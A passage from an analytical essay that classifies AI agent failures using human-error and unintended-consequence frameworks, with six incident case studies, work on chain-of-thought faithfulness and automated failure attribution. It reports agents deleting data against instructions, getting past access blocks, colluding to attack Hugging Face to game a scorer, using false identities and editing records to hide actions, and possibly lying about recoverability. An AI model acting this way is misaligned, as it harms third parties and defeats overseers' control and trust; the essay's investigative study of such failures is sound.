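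In this simple case, incoherence adds no information beyond the failure rate. When the agent can go wrong in several ways, incoherence also shows whether it keeps making the same error or makes a different one each time.

Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question, on tasks including science questions and software repairs. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as coherent or less so on the hardest ones. The main models dated from 2025, and the study did not investigate the mechanism.

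Bias and variance describe the pattern of errors across runs, while Reason's categories describe how an action relates to a plan. The paper compares failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents and those dominated by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but a model can also make consistent errors while pursuing the right goal. For example, a model that always looks for a trick in a riddle seems to be trying to give the right answer, and it makes a rule-based mistake.

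### The objection that AI errors are unlike human ones

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that AI mistakes are very different from human ones, and an article from United Nations University repeats the argument. People tend to make errors at the edges of their knowledge and when they are tired or distracted, and they often know when they don't understand a subject. Language models, on this view, make errors at random across all subjects, and with complete confidence. A model might solve a complex equation and then state that cabbages eat goats. If so, categories based on human error could mislead investigators, and safeguards designed for human error could miss the models' failures.

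The claim that model errors are random is too strong. Models lose track of prohibitions more readily than requirements, and they get altered riddles wrong in predictable ways. The United Nations University article itself lists similarities between model and human errors, including a tendency to default to familiar information and to remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle.

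But the objection is right that the same kind of error can occur in different places. Fascendini and colleagues also gave their riddles to 100 people, who solved 80.5% of the altered versions and only 50.5% of the genuine ones. People tended to be too literal, while models looked for tricks. Both over-applied a familiar approach, so "rule-based mistake" can describe either. But anyone who predicted the models' mistakes from people's mistakes would have picked the wrong riddles.

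Human-error categories can arguably describe an agent's behaviour without implying that it has a human-like mind. An investigator can compare a written plan with the command that followed it, and can check whether an instruction was still in the context window. Neither requires a view about whether the agent has subjective experience.

The categories of slip, lapse and mistake fit a language-model agent well, but Rasmussen's three levels of performance (skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based) fit less well. The levels distinguish automatic routines from conscious control, and a model has no obvious equivalent. It generates a copied file path and a page of reasoning by the same process, one token at a time. For an agent, "rule-based" therefore has to mean only that it gave a response suited to a familiar type of case and would have responded differently if the case had looked less familiar.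 An investigator can test this by making the case look less familiar and running the agent again.

Remedies for human error also need separate testing on agents. People often catch an error by thinking for longer, but in *TuringSpace* the attempts with the longest reasoning contained more invented observations than those with the shortest (85% against 58%). Reminders seem to transfer to agents better. When Chen had the scaffolding restore the rule after every compaction, using about 47 *tokens* (the small units of text a model processes), none of the seven models broke it.

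## Six recorded agent failures sorted under both schemes

Chen knew why his agents broke a rule because he had removed it himself. After a real incident, outsiders have only the evidence that someone kept and published. Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 have public records detailed enough to attempt a classification. The labels below are new analysis, and someone with the complete traces might change them.

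### Whose action, and which consequence

Before choosing a label, an investigator should write down the actor, the actor's purpose, the act and the consequence. The actor may be the agent, its developer, its operator or the user who gave it the task. The investigator can then apply Reason's questions to the act and check whether the actor knowingly broke a rule. Before choosing any of Merton's sources, the investigator can also check whether the actor foresaw the consequence.

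The actor has to come first because one incident can contain several actors' failures. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting emails from her inbox without her approval. She had already used it on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had previously acknowledged that the tool was unfinished. Each of the three can be the actor:

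| Actor | Act | Error category | Merton's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Deletes emails without approval | Lapse | Ignorance |
| Yue, the user | Gives the agent her real inbox because it handled the test inbox well | Rule-based mistake | Error, as habit |
| Steinberger, the developer | Releases a tool that he considers unfinished | None, if he accepted the risk | None, if he foresaw failures of this kind |

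All three rows may be right, and each suggests a different repair. The scaffolding could restore lost instructions, Yue could test the agent on a copy of a full-sized inbox, and Steinberger could prevent an unfinished tool from deleting anything permanently. Two investigators who didn't specify whose action they were classifying might argue over "lapse" and "habit" without noticing that they meant different actions.

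The main actor in each of the six cases below is the agent, meaning the model together with its scaffolding. Where a written plan is public, it stands in for the agent's intention. A label counts as clear if the public record supports it better than the strongest alternative.

### OpenClaw's lost instruction

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes her screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". It then ran commands with comments about clearing everything old. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It continued until she reached the computer it was running on and shut it down.

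Accounts differ on the damage, but the labels don't depend on how many emails were deleted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails, while Particle.news ran the headline *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

If Yue's explanation is right, the agent had a lapse, because its original task was to make suggestions and wait, and it had lost that instruction by the time it deleted anything. On Merton's list, this fits under ignorance. Chen's compaction experiments also make Yue's explanation plausible.

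The strongest alternative classification is a violation. Particle.news describes screenshots in which the agent acknowledges violating its instructions and apologises. But the apology came after Yue complained, so it shows only that the agent could recognise the instruction by then. The summary that the scaffolding wrote during compaction would settle the question. If the summary still contained the instruction to wait, the agent either overlooked or disregarded it.

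The ignored stop messages need a separate explanation, since Yue sent them after compaction had removed the original instruction. The scaffolding may have held them until the agent finished its current commands, in which case the model would not yet have received them. If the model did receive them and continued, a violation is much more likely. An investigator would need a record of when the scaffolding passed each message to the model.

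### Replit's deleted database

The Replit case began with a similar complaint but is less well documented. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also ordered a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database.

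Much of the public evidence about the cause consists of the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part". SFist (2025) reports that the agent also said it had "panicked" and ignored a directive to show all proposed changes before making them.

If those answers were reliable, the deletion would be a violation, but they are weak evidence because the agent wrote them after Lemkin had told it what it had done wrong. Tom's Hardware also reports that Lemkin had earlier asked the agent for an apology email and found lies or half-truths in it. The strongest alternative classification is a lapse, since nine days of work could easily have pushed the freeze instruction out of the context window. The agent might also have thought that the command was a repair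 and that the freeze covered only new features, which would make the deletion a rule-based mistake.

An investigator who chose Merton's immediacy of interest because the agent said it "panicked" would also be relying on the same doubtful answer. If the agent knew the command would destroy live data, it foresaw the loss and none of Merton's sources applies. If it took the database for a disposable test copy, it made an error in appraising the situation. To choose a label under either scheme, an investigator would need the text in the model's context window at the time and whatever the agent wrote just before the command.

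The agent then said that the data was impossible to recover, which was either a second error or a lie. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverses changes to the database, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Replit recovered the data. If the agent believed its claim, it made a mistake, and Merton's source would be ignorance or error, depending on whether it had the documentation. But SFist reports Lemkin's view that the agent was attempting a cover-up, in which case it knew the claim was false and made no error.

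Lemkin seems to have believed the claim. If we treat him as the actor, Merton's category of ignorance fits well, because he needed a fact that he could have looked up in the documentation.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Lemkin's agent had an instruction from its user, whereas the refusals in the Medicare case came from someone else's computer system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the agent's search as part of an internal test. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

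The agent reached some non-public files, including parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the Australian government described the impact as relatively minor.

The best label is probably a violation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, said that the agent was being told no and found a way around the blocks. The deputy prime minister initially said that the agent's contact with three other public bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared entirely normal. But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails released in November, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to the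 Medicare portal. This makes a violation somewhat more likely, because a single misunderstood error message doesn't easily explain why the agent looked for restricted data in two places.

But the agent could have misunderstood both. When a request fails during ordinary programming work, an agent should usually try another approach. If it treated the portal's refusals as technical faults, it misapplied that rule, and the intrusion was a rule-based mistake. The classification depends on how the agent interpreted the refusals. Albanese's description assumes that it understood them as a prohibition, but the blocks alone aren't evidence of that.

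Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the use of the agent was "accidental". This doesn't contradict Albanese's description of what the agent did, because Kwon was describing what OpenAI intended. OpenAI could have caused the intrusion by accident even if its agent knowingly broke a rule.

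Merton's list is no easier to apply. If the agent knew it lacked permission, it anticipated the unauthorised access. If it didn't know, the access might have resulted from error, or from an interest in finding the answer so strong that the agent never considered whose system it was using. Nobody can choose between these without seeing the agent's reasoning.

OpenAI's decision to delay telling Australia is easier to classify. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it sent an email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff at the agency responsible saw the email about 36 hours later. Kwon told the inquiry that the situation was novel and that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. If that was why it waited, the delay was a knowledge-based mistake and, in Merton's terms, an error in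 choosing a course of action. If the company delayed to avoid embarrassment, neither label fits.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left far more evidence of what they understood. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code called the *flag*. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from each other and the internet, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

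At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered their work cheating. An investigator with only this early evidence could reasonably have classified the case under Merton's ignorance or error, because the agents seemed to have misunderstood the limits of their task.

A month later, OpenAI and METR published some of the agents' reasoning. In an excerpt from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then adds, "Yet goal solution." METR concluded that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, which makes the failure a violation.

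The agents also made a mistake about what the attack could achieve. They had worked out how to produce the flag, but had read in the benchmark's public paper that the scorer would check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version didn't make that check. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The mistake was knowledge-based, because the agents had reasoned about an unfamiliar system from an incomplete model of it.

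"Violation" fits some agents better than others. One agent recognised that its task didn't cover Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. It may have made a rule-based mistake by following a sensible rule, to proceed once it had permission, without asking whether the sender could give permission. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". To label all 700 agents separately, an investigator would need to know what each one believed about its permission when it joined. METR had about 1,300 long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

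Merton's label depends on which consequence the investigator picks. The agents were trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, so they anticipated the intrusion, and none of his sources explains it. They didn't anticipate that the effort wouldn't help their scores. Ignorance fits that outcome, because the public paper described a check that OpenAI's private version lacked. But an investigator who wants to protect companies like Hugging Face will care about the intrusion.

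Merton's immediacy of interest does not fit this case, because many of the agents that were stuck considered the other consequences in writing. Frustration with an impossible task may still help explain why agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

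Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert found agents in an ExploitGym test using a message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the main intrusion began.

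The responders' advice was a mistake, and Merton would probably call it an error in inferring the future situation. The failure of the leaders responsible for handling incidents fits ignorance, because OpenAI says they didn't know about the message board when they dealt with the outage. OpenAI is therefore too broad to treat as a single actor, since some of its staff had information that others lacked.

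### Claude's false belief in a simulation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each run, the agent had to find a flag in a fictional scenario, and its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the provider had left the environment connected to the internet.

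The six runs make up three incidents with three different models. The Claude Mythos 5 incident has the most detailed account of the model's reasoning, so it is the one classified here. The agent published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026 and partly because it didn't recognise the *certificate authorities*, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. When automated security scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

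This looks like a knowledge-based mistake. The agent had no ready rule for telling a simulation from the real internet, and it reasoned its way to the wrong answer. The strongest alternative is a violation, in which the agent wanted to publish the package and invented an excuse. Its interpretation of the scanners counts against this, because it kept applying its belief after publishing, when it no longer needed an excuse. Replaying the run with a prompt saying that the internet is real could provide better evidence. If the agent still published the package, the belief probably wasn't what led it to act.

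Two of Merton's sources, ignorance and error, seem to apply. The agent did not know it was connected to the internet because the prompt gave it false information, and Anthropic thinks a truthful prompt might have changed its behaviour. The agent also misjudged its situation. It needed an account to publish the package, and to get one it tried to obtain an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

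In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in each of four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which was a mistake. The other two are harder to classify. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag, so the agent may have had no explicit rule to break. If it knew it was attacking an uninvolved company, it also foresaw the harm. In that case, neither scheme has a label for the failure, unless the investigator counts something the model learned in safety training as a rule.

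The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real, which is good evidence that it had attacked because it falsely believed the target wasn't real. Opus 4.7 reached the same point but continued.

In Merton's terms, Anthropic's failure as the operator was ignorance, because neither company knew the test machines had internet access. Reason's types fit less well, since a misunderstanding between two organisations isn't obviously a slip, a lapse or a mistake by either one. The communication category from the study of junior doctors' prescribing errors fits better. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. That is largely a judgement about which actor's error matters more, and Opus 4.7's persistence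 is the strongest reason to disagree with it.

### The UK's cybersecurity test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its agents to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

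The most serious actions came from an agent that tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Violation seems the best label for the agent's conduct, by a small margin, because the agent hid what it was doing. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. But AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, so the agent may not have known that it was breaking a rule. The concealment also doesn't prove that the agent knew the maintainer was real, since an agent that thought it was playing against a fictional maintainer would also have had a reason to hide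 its actions.

The strongest alternative classification is therefore a knowledge-based mistake, in which the agent wrongly concluded that the people were part of the exercise. How far the model recognised that it was acting against real people is uncertain, according to AISI's technical paper as quoted by Willison. If the agent knew they were real but knew of no rule against deceiving them, neither scheme has a good label for the failure, as was also the case for two of the Opus 4.7 runs.

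AISI also found that some prompts had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope of the task. That false belief may have contributed in those runs, but the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed. Correcting the prompts would therefore probably not have fixed the problem completely.

On a literal reading of Reason's questions, the agent made a mistake, because its plan failed when the maintainer rejected the code. But AISI would hardly have been more pleased if the plan had worked. The failure that matters here is the agent's attempt to deceive people, so the investigator has to judge the act against what AISI wanted from the test.

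Merton's list has a different problem, because the most serious consequence never happened. The maintainer did have to deal with a deceptive request, and an investigator could ask whether the agent foresaw that. If the agent thought he was fictional, the cause was ignorance or error, and if it knew he was real, none of Merton's sources applies. Neither answer covers the harm that the code could have caused, which is why the case matters.

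The failure is easy to classify under both schemes if AISI is treated as the actor. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. This is a rule-based mistake, because the rule suited earlier models but not the new ones. It is also a good example of what Merton called habit. Both labels suggest reviewing the permission whenever the models change. AISI now plans to require an active justification for internet access.

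### How the six cases sort

The table shows the best label for each agent, with the strongest rival in brackets. A question mark means the public record doesn't clearly favour the best label.

| Case | Error category | Merton's source | Fact that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw inbox | Lapse (violation) | Ignorance (error) | Whether the summary kept the instruction to wait |
| Replit database | Violation? (lapse) | Error? (none, because foreseen) | What the agent had in its context window and wrote before deleting |
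| Medicare portal | Violation? (rule-based mistake) | None, because foreseen? (immediacy of interest) | How the agent interpreted the refusals |
| Hugging Face | Violation and knowledge-based mistake (rule-based mistake for some agents) | None, because foreseen (immediacy of interest) | What each agent believed about its permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 package | Knowledge-based mistake (violation) | Ignorance and error (error alone) | Whether it would have published the package after a truthful prompt |
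| AISI test | Violation? (knowledge-based mistake) | None, because foreseen? (ignorance or error) | Whether the agent knew the people were real |

Counting the cases gives the following result:

| | One clear label | Several labels | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error categories | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Merton's sources | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The error categories do slightly better, but only because of two close decisions. If Claude's ignorance had seemed unimportant next to its error, Merton's list would also have had two clear labels. The schemes also differ on the Hugging Face attack, which Reason's scheme can classify as a violation but Merton's list can't explain, because the agents foresaw the intrusion.

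More evidence would not change that result, but it could help with the Replit, Medicare and AISI cases. Under both schemes, classifying those three depends on what the agent knew or believed when it acted. That information is missing, so switching schemes would not solve the problem.

Organisations were often easier to classify than their agents because OpenAI and AISI both explained why they made particular decisions. These explanations deserve some suspicion, since de Zwart's point about policymakers and blame also applies to companies and research institutes. Internal messages written before each incident would be better evidence than statements made afterwards.

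The six cases show how the schemes classify failures, but not how common each category is. All six were embarrassing or damaging enough to attract attention, and four come from internal tests in which the models lacked some of their usual safeguards. No case was labelled a slip, though *Taxi* suggests that agents regularly write wrong arguments. Even if the six had been picked at random, slips could still make up as much as 39% of all failures, at the 95% confidence level.

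## What an investigator can establish after the fact

Fuller records could help settle which labels fit the Replit, Medicare and AISI cases. But some questions would stay open even if an investigator had complete access to the agent.

### Causes and purposes

Merton warned about two difficulties in studying unanticipated consequences. One is *causal imputation*, or deciding how far an outcome resulted from the action. For example, he asked how far Prohibition was responsible for the spread of organised crime in the United States. He offered no general solution and thought researchers had to solve the problem case by case.

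In the disk-space case, the trace contains the command that deleted the folder, but that may not be enough to establish the consequences of the deletion. Suppose a technician had already scheduled a wipe of the whole server for that weekend. By Merton's strict definition, the only consequence of the agent's deletion would then be the loss of a few days' use of the data. The trace wouldn't include the technician's schedule, because it wasn't part of the agent's session.

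An investigator can often rerun an agent with one thing changed, which Merton could not do with historical events such as Prohibition. Reruns are less useful when the agent has dealt with other people. In AISI's test, a maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, and a rerun cannot show what he would have done if the agent had invented a more convincing identity.

Merton's other difficulty is establishing what the actor intended, since people sometimes claim afterwards that they intended whatever happened. His example is a horseman who was thrown from his horse and said he was only dismounting. Merton thought it was easy to exaggerate this problem. His test was whether the action, the situation, the claimed purpose and what else we know about the actor make sense together. An agent's claim that it "removed redundant data as planned" fails this test if nothing earlier in its trace mentions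 a plan or a second copy.

To choose between ignorance and error, an investigator also has to know what the actor could have known. This is mostly a question about the surroundings. In the disk-space case, she can restore the server and check whether the agent's tools could have opened a file that identified the only copy. (If she can name that file, her finding is also more than Merton's tautology about ignorance.)

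Investigators will find it harder to establish whether the agent never considered a consequence or considered it and dismissed it, which would put the case outside Merton's list. If the agent wrote "this may be the only copy" before the deletion, it very probably took the loss into account, but it may have done so even if it wrote nothing about copies.

### Plans, departures and finished work

To classify a failure with Reason's categories, an investigator needs to know the agent's plan, the point where its actions departed from that plan (if they did), and whether the agent was acting from routine, following a rule or reasoning at that point.

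Raymond Panko faced the same requirement in his research on spreadsheet errors. Suppose a forecast multiplies last year's sales by 1.5 when the expected growth is 5%. The finished cell doesn't show whether the author mistyped 1.05 (a slip) or believed growth would be 50% (a mistake).

Nearly all research on spreadsheet errors starts from finished spreadsheets, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, points out that Reason's error types best suit studies that observe people at work, and that Rasmussen developed his levels in such a study. Rasmussen's technicians talked aloud as they worked, and without that commentary a researcher normally can't tell whether someone was applying a rule or reasoning from general knowledge. So Panko wants anyone who applies these categories to finished work to show first that different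 people classify the same errors the same way.

The errors left in finished work are also an unrepresentative sample of the errors people make. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy* describes a study in which students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. About 60% were execution errors, such as miscalculations, but the students caught 83% of these as they worked, so execution errors made up only 29% of the errors left at the end. Skipped steps were 9% of all the errors, but the students caught none of them, so they also made up 29% of the errors left.

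An agent's trace records the errors that the agent noticed and corrected, while the server's final state shows only the ones it missed. If agents resemble those students at all, an investigator who counted errors only by examining damaged servers would undercount slips.

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel borrowed two terms from genetics to distinguish observation from inference. The *phenotype* of an erroneous action is what an observer can see, such as skipping a step, repeating it, doing it too early or acting on the wrong object. The *genotype* is the cause, which the investigator has to infer. The deletion of the dataset has the phenotype "wrong object", and the nine versions described earlier give it nine possible genotypes. One genotype can also produce several phenotypes. An agent that has lost the instruction to leave a dataset alone might delete it, move it or publish it.

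Most labels in both schemes are claims about a failure's genotype (its underlying cause). Two investigators with the same command log should at least agree on the phenotype (what the agent observably did), so it makes sense to record that first. They can then treat "slip" or "ignorance" as a hypothesis and note the evidence for it.

### What an agent writes about itself

A chain of thought looks a lot like the commentary of Rasmussen's technicians. A trace would therefore be much better evidence than a finished spreadsheet if the written reasoning reflects what produced the action, but it may not.

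Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

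Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

A hint in a quiz question can also easily influence a model's answer without being mentioned, because the model can use it without working anything out. A complicated plan is harder to carry out without writing some of it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their doubts and methods at length, and it would be strange to assume that none of this discussion affected what they did.

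Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore needs to ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the chain of thought, since the trace won't show this.

Explanations that an agent gives afterwards deserve even less trust. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another Anthropic study, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model's computation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the computation the study had traced.

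An agent that says it "panicked" may likewise be producing the explanation a person would give after such a failure. Unlike the horseman, who remembered falling off, an agent whose context has been compacted may be explaining its action from a summary that leaves out the reasoning it wrote at the time.

### Knowing how it ended

An investigator who has a complete trace still reads it knowing the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) reports three experiments on how that knowledge affects people's judgement.

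In Fischhoff's experiment, students read short passages about real but unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. For each event, they estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. The students were randomly assigned to five groups. One group learned nothing about the outcome. The other four each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups received false information.

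Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment and made 24 comparisons between students who thought an outcome had happened and students who didn't know the outcome. In all 24, the first group rated the outcome as more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version, students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%.

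The extra sentence also changed which facts seemed relevant. One fact in the passage was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a line in a trace such as "last opened eleven months ago" may look like an obvious warning only to someone who knows that the dataset is gone.

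Fischhoff's other two experiments come closer to an investigator's job. In one, he asked students who had read an outcome to answer as if they didn't know it, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. In the other, he asked students who had read an outcome to guess the answers of students who hadn't, and the average effect was 8.7 points.

Later evidence is less consistent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failed ones. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable after it happened, the opposite of the usual bias.

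*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* suggests that people may be able to correct for hindsight bias. Participants who already knew the outcome first estimated its probability from hindsight, at 58.9% on average. When the experimenters then told them to judge from foresight, the average fell to 49.2%.

People also judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly. In a study described in *Perspectives on Human Error* (Woods and Cook), anaesthetists reviewed cases with identical care but different outcomes. They consistently rated the care substandard when the patient had come to harm and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) calls the attribution of error a social and psychological process, not an objective, technical one.

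In the disk-space case, hindsight would bias an investigator towards "error" over "ignorance", because the warning signs now look obvious. It could also make her mistake a reasonable routine for a bad rule.

Fischhoff pointed out that nobody can say for certain what the right probability was for a single event like the war in Nepal. An investigator can do better with an agent, because replays give a rate. If 19 of 20 runs leave the dataset alone, the deletion was not inevitable, however it looks afterwards. But the rate only measures how often the agent deletes the dataset, not how clearly the evidence warned against it. To judge that, the investigator could show colleagues the trace up to the step before the deletion, without the outcome, and ask which facts worry them. (This precaution follows from the experiments, but none of them tried it on agent traces.)

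### Finding the decisive step

An investigator may have to search hundreds of steps to find where an agent departed from its plan. Conventional programs often stop with an error message at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently and continue to a wrong or unsafe result. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to do the search.

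The usual test is Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems, with the decisive step labeled in each run. The benchmark's creators reported that their best method found that step only 14.2% of the time.

Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave the logs to a dozen models, including these three:

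| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so these models do far better than random guessing. They still pick the wrong step in about half of the short logs and well over half of the long ones. The differences between the models mean little. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so the best model on the long logs would have got 11 right, one more than each of the other two. The 95% interval around its score runs from about 24% to 58%.

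Models may also contain more information about the failure than their answers show, which Zheng and colleagues call a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify the decisive step. With a small model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%.

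That name may be too strong. The probes learned from labelled examples, so they could have picked up which kinds of step the benchmark's annotators tend to blame, which the model could not have learned from its prompt. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also examined models' internal states and found that these separated decisive steps from others only to a limited extent.

The difficulty arises partly because researchers define the decisive step differently. Zheng and colleagues define it as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *DeFA* (2026) counts a step as decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue from there would turn failure into success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which no continuation could succeed.

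Suppose the disk-space agent misreads a folder listing at step 3, plans the deletion at step 7 and carries it out at step 10. Zheng and colleagues' definition points to step 3. All three steps could pass *DeFA*'s test, and its method would then compare how directly each one explains the failure. The definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* points to step 10, because until then the agent could still have checked the folder and cancelled the deletion. An investigator who looked only at step 10 would see a correctly typed command and might miss the misreading that led to it.

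The labels come from human judgement. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls such annotations costly and often ambiguous, so an automated method that disagrees with them isn't always wrong. Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by creating the error themselves. *HPFA* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a method trained partly on runs where researchers had inserted a fault and so knew its location. But inserted faults may be easier to spot than the errors agents make on their own.

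For now, automated methods seem most useful for suggesting a few steps that a person should read closely. AgentRx, one such method, has a model write conditions that a correct run should satisfy and then checks each step against them. An investigator can inspect the list of failed checks even if she disagrees with its final verdict.

Identifying the decisive step shows where a failure happened, but not why. Woods and Cook observe that the search for causes tends to stop at the person closest to the failure who could have acted differently. By 1947, military investigators had attributed a number of crashes to pilot error. Fitts and Jones then studied pilots in the cockpit and found that the layout of displays and controls led them to misread instruments and operate the wrong controls. An investigator who stops at "the agent went wrong at step 10" could miss a badly designed tool in the same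 way.

### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to look beyond the agent's last action. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three kinds:

- *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
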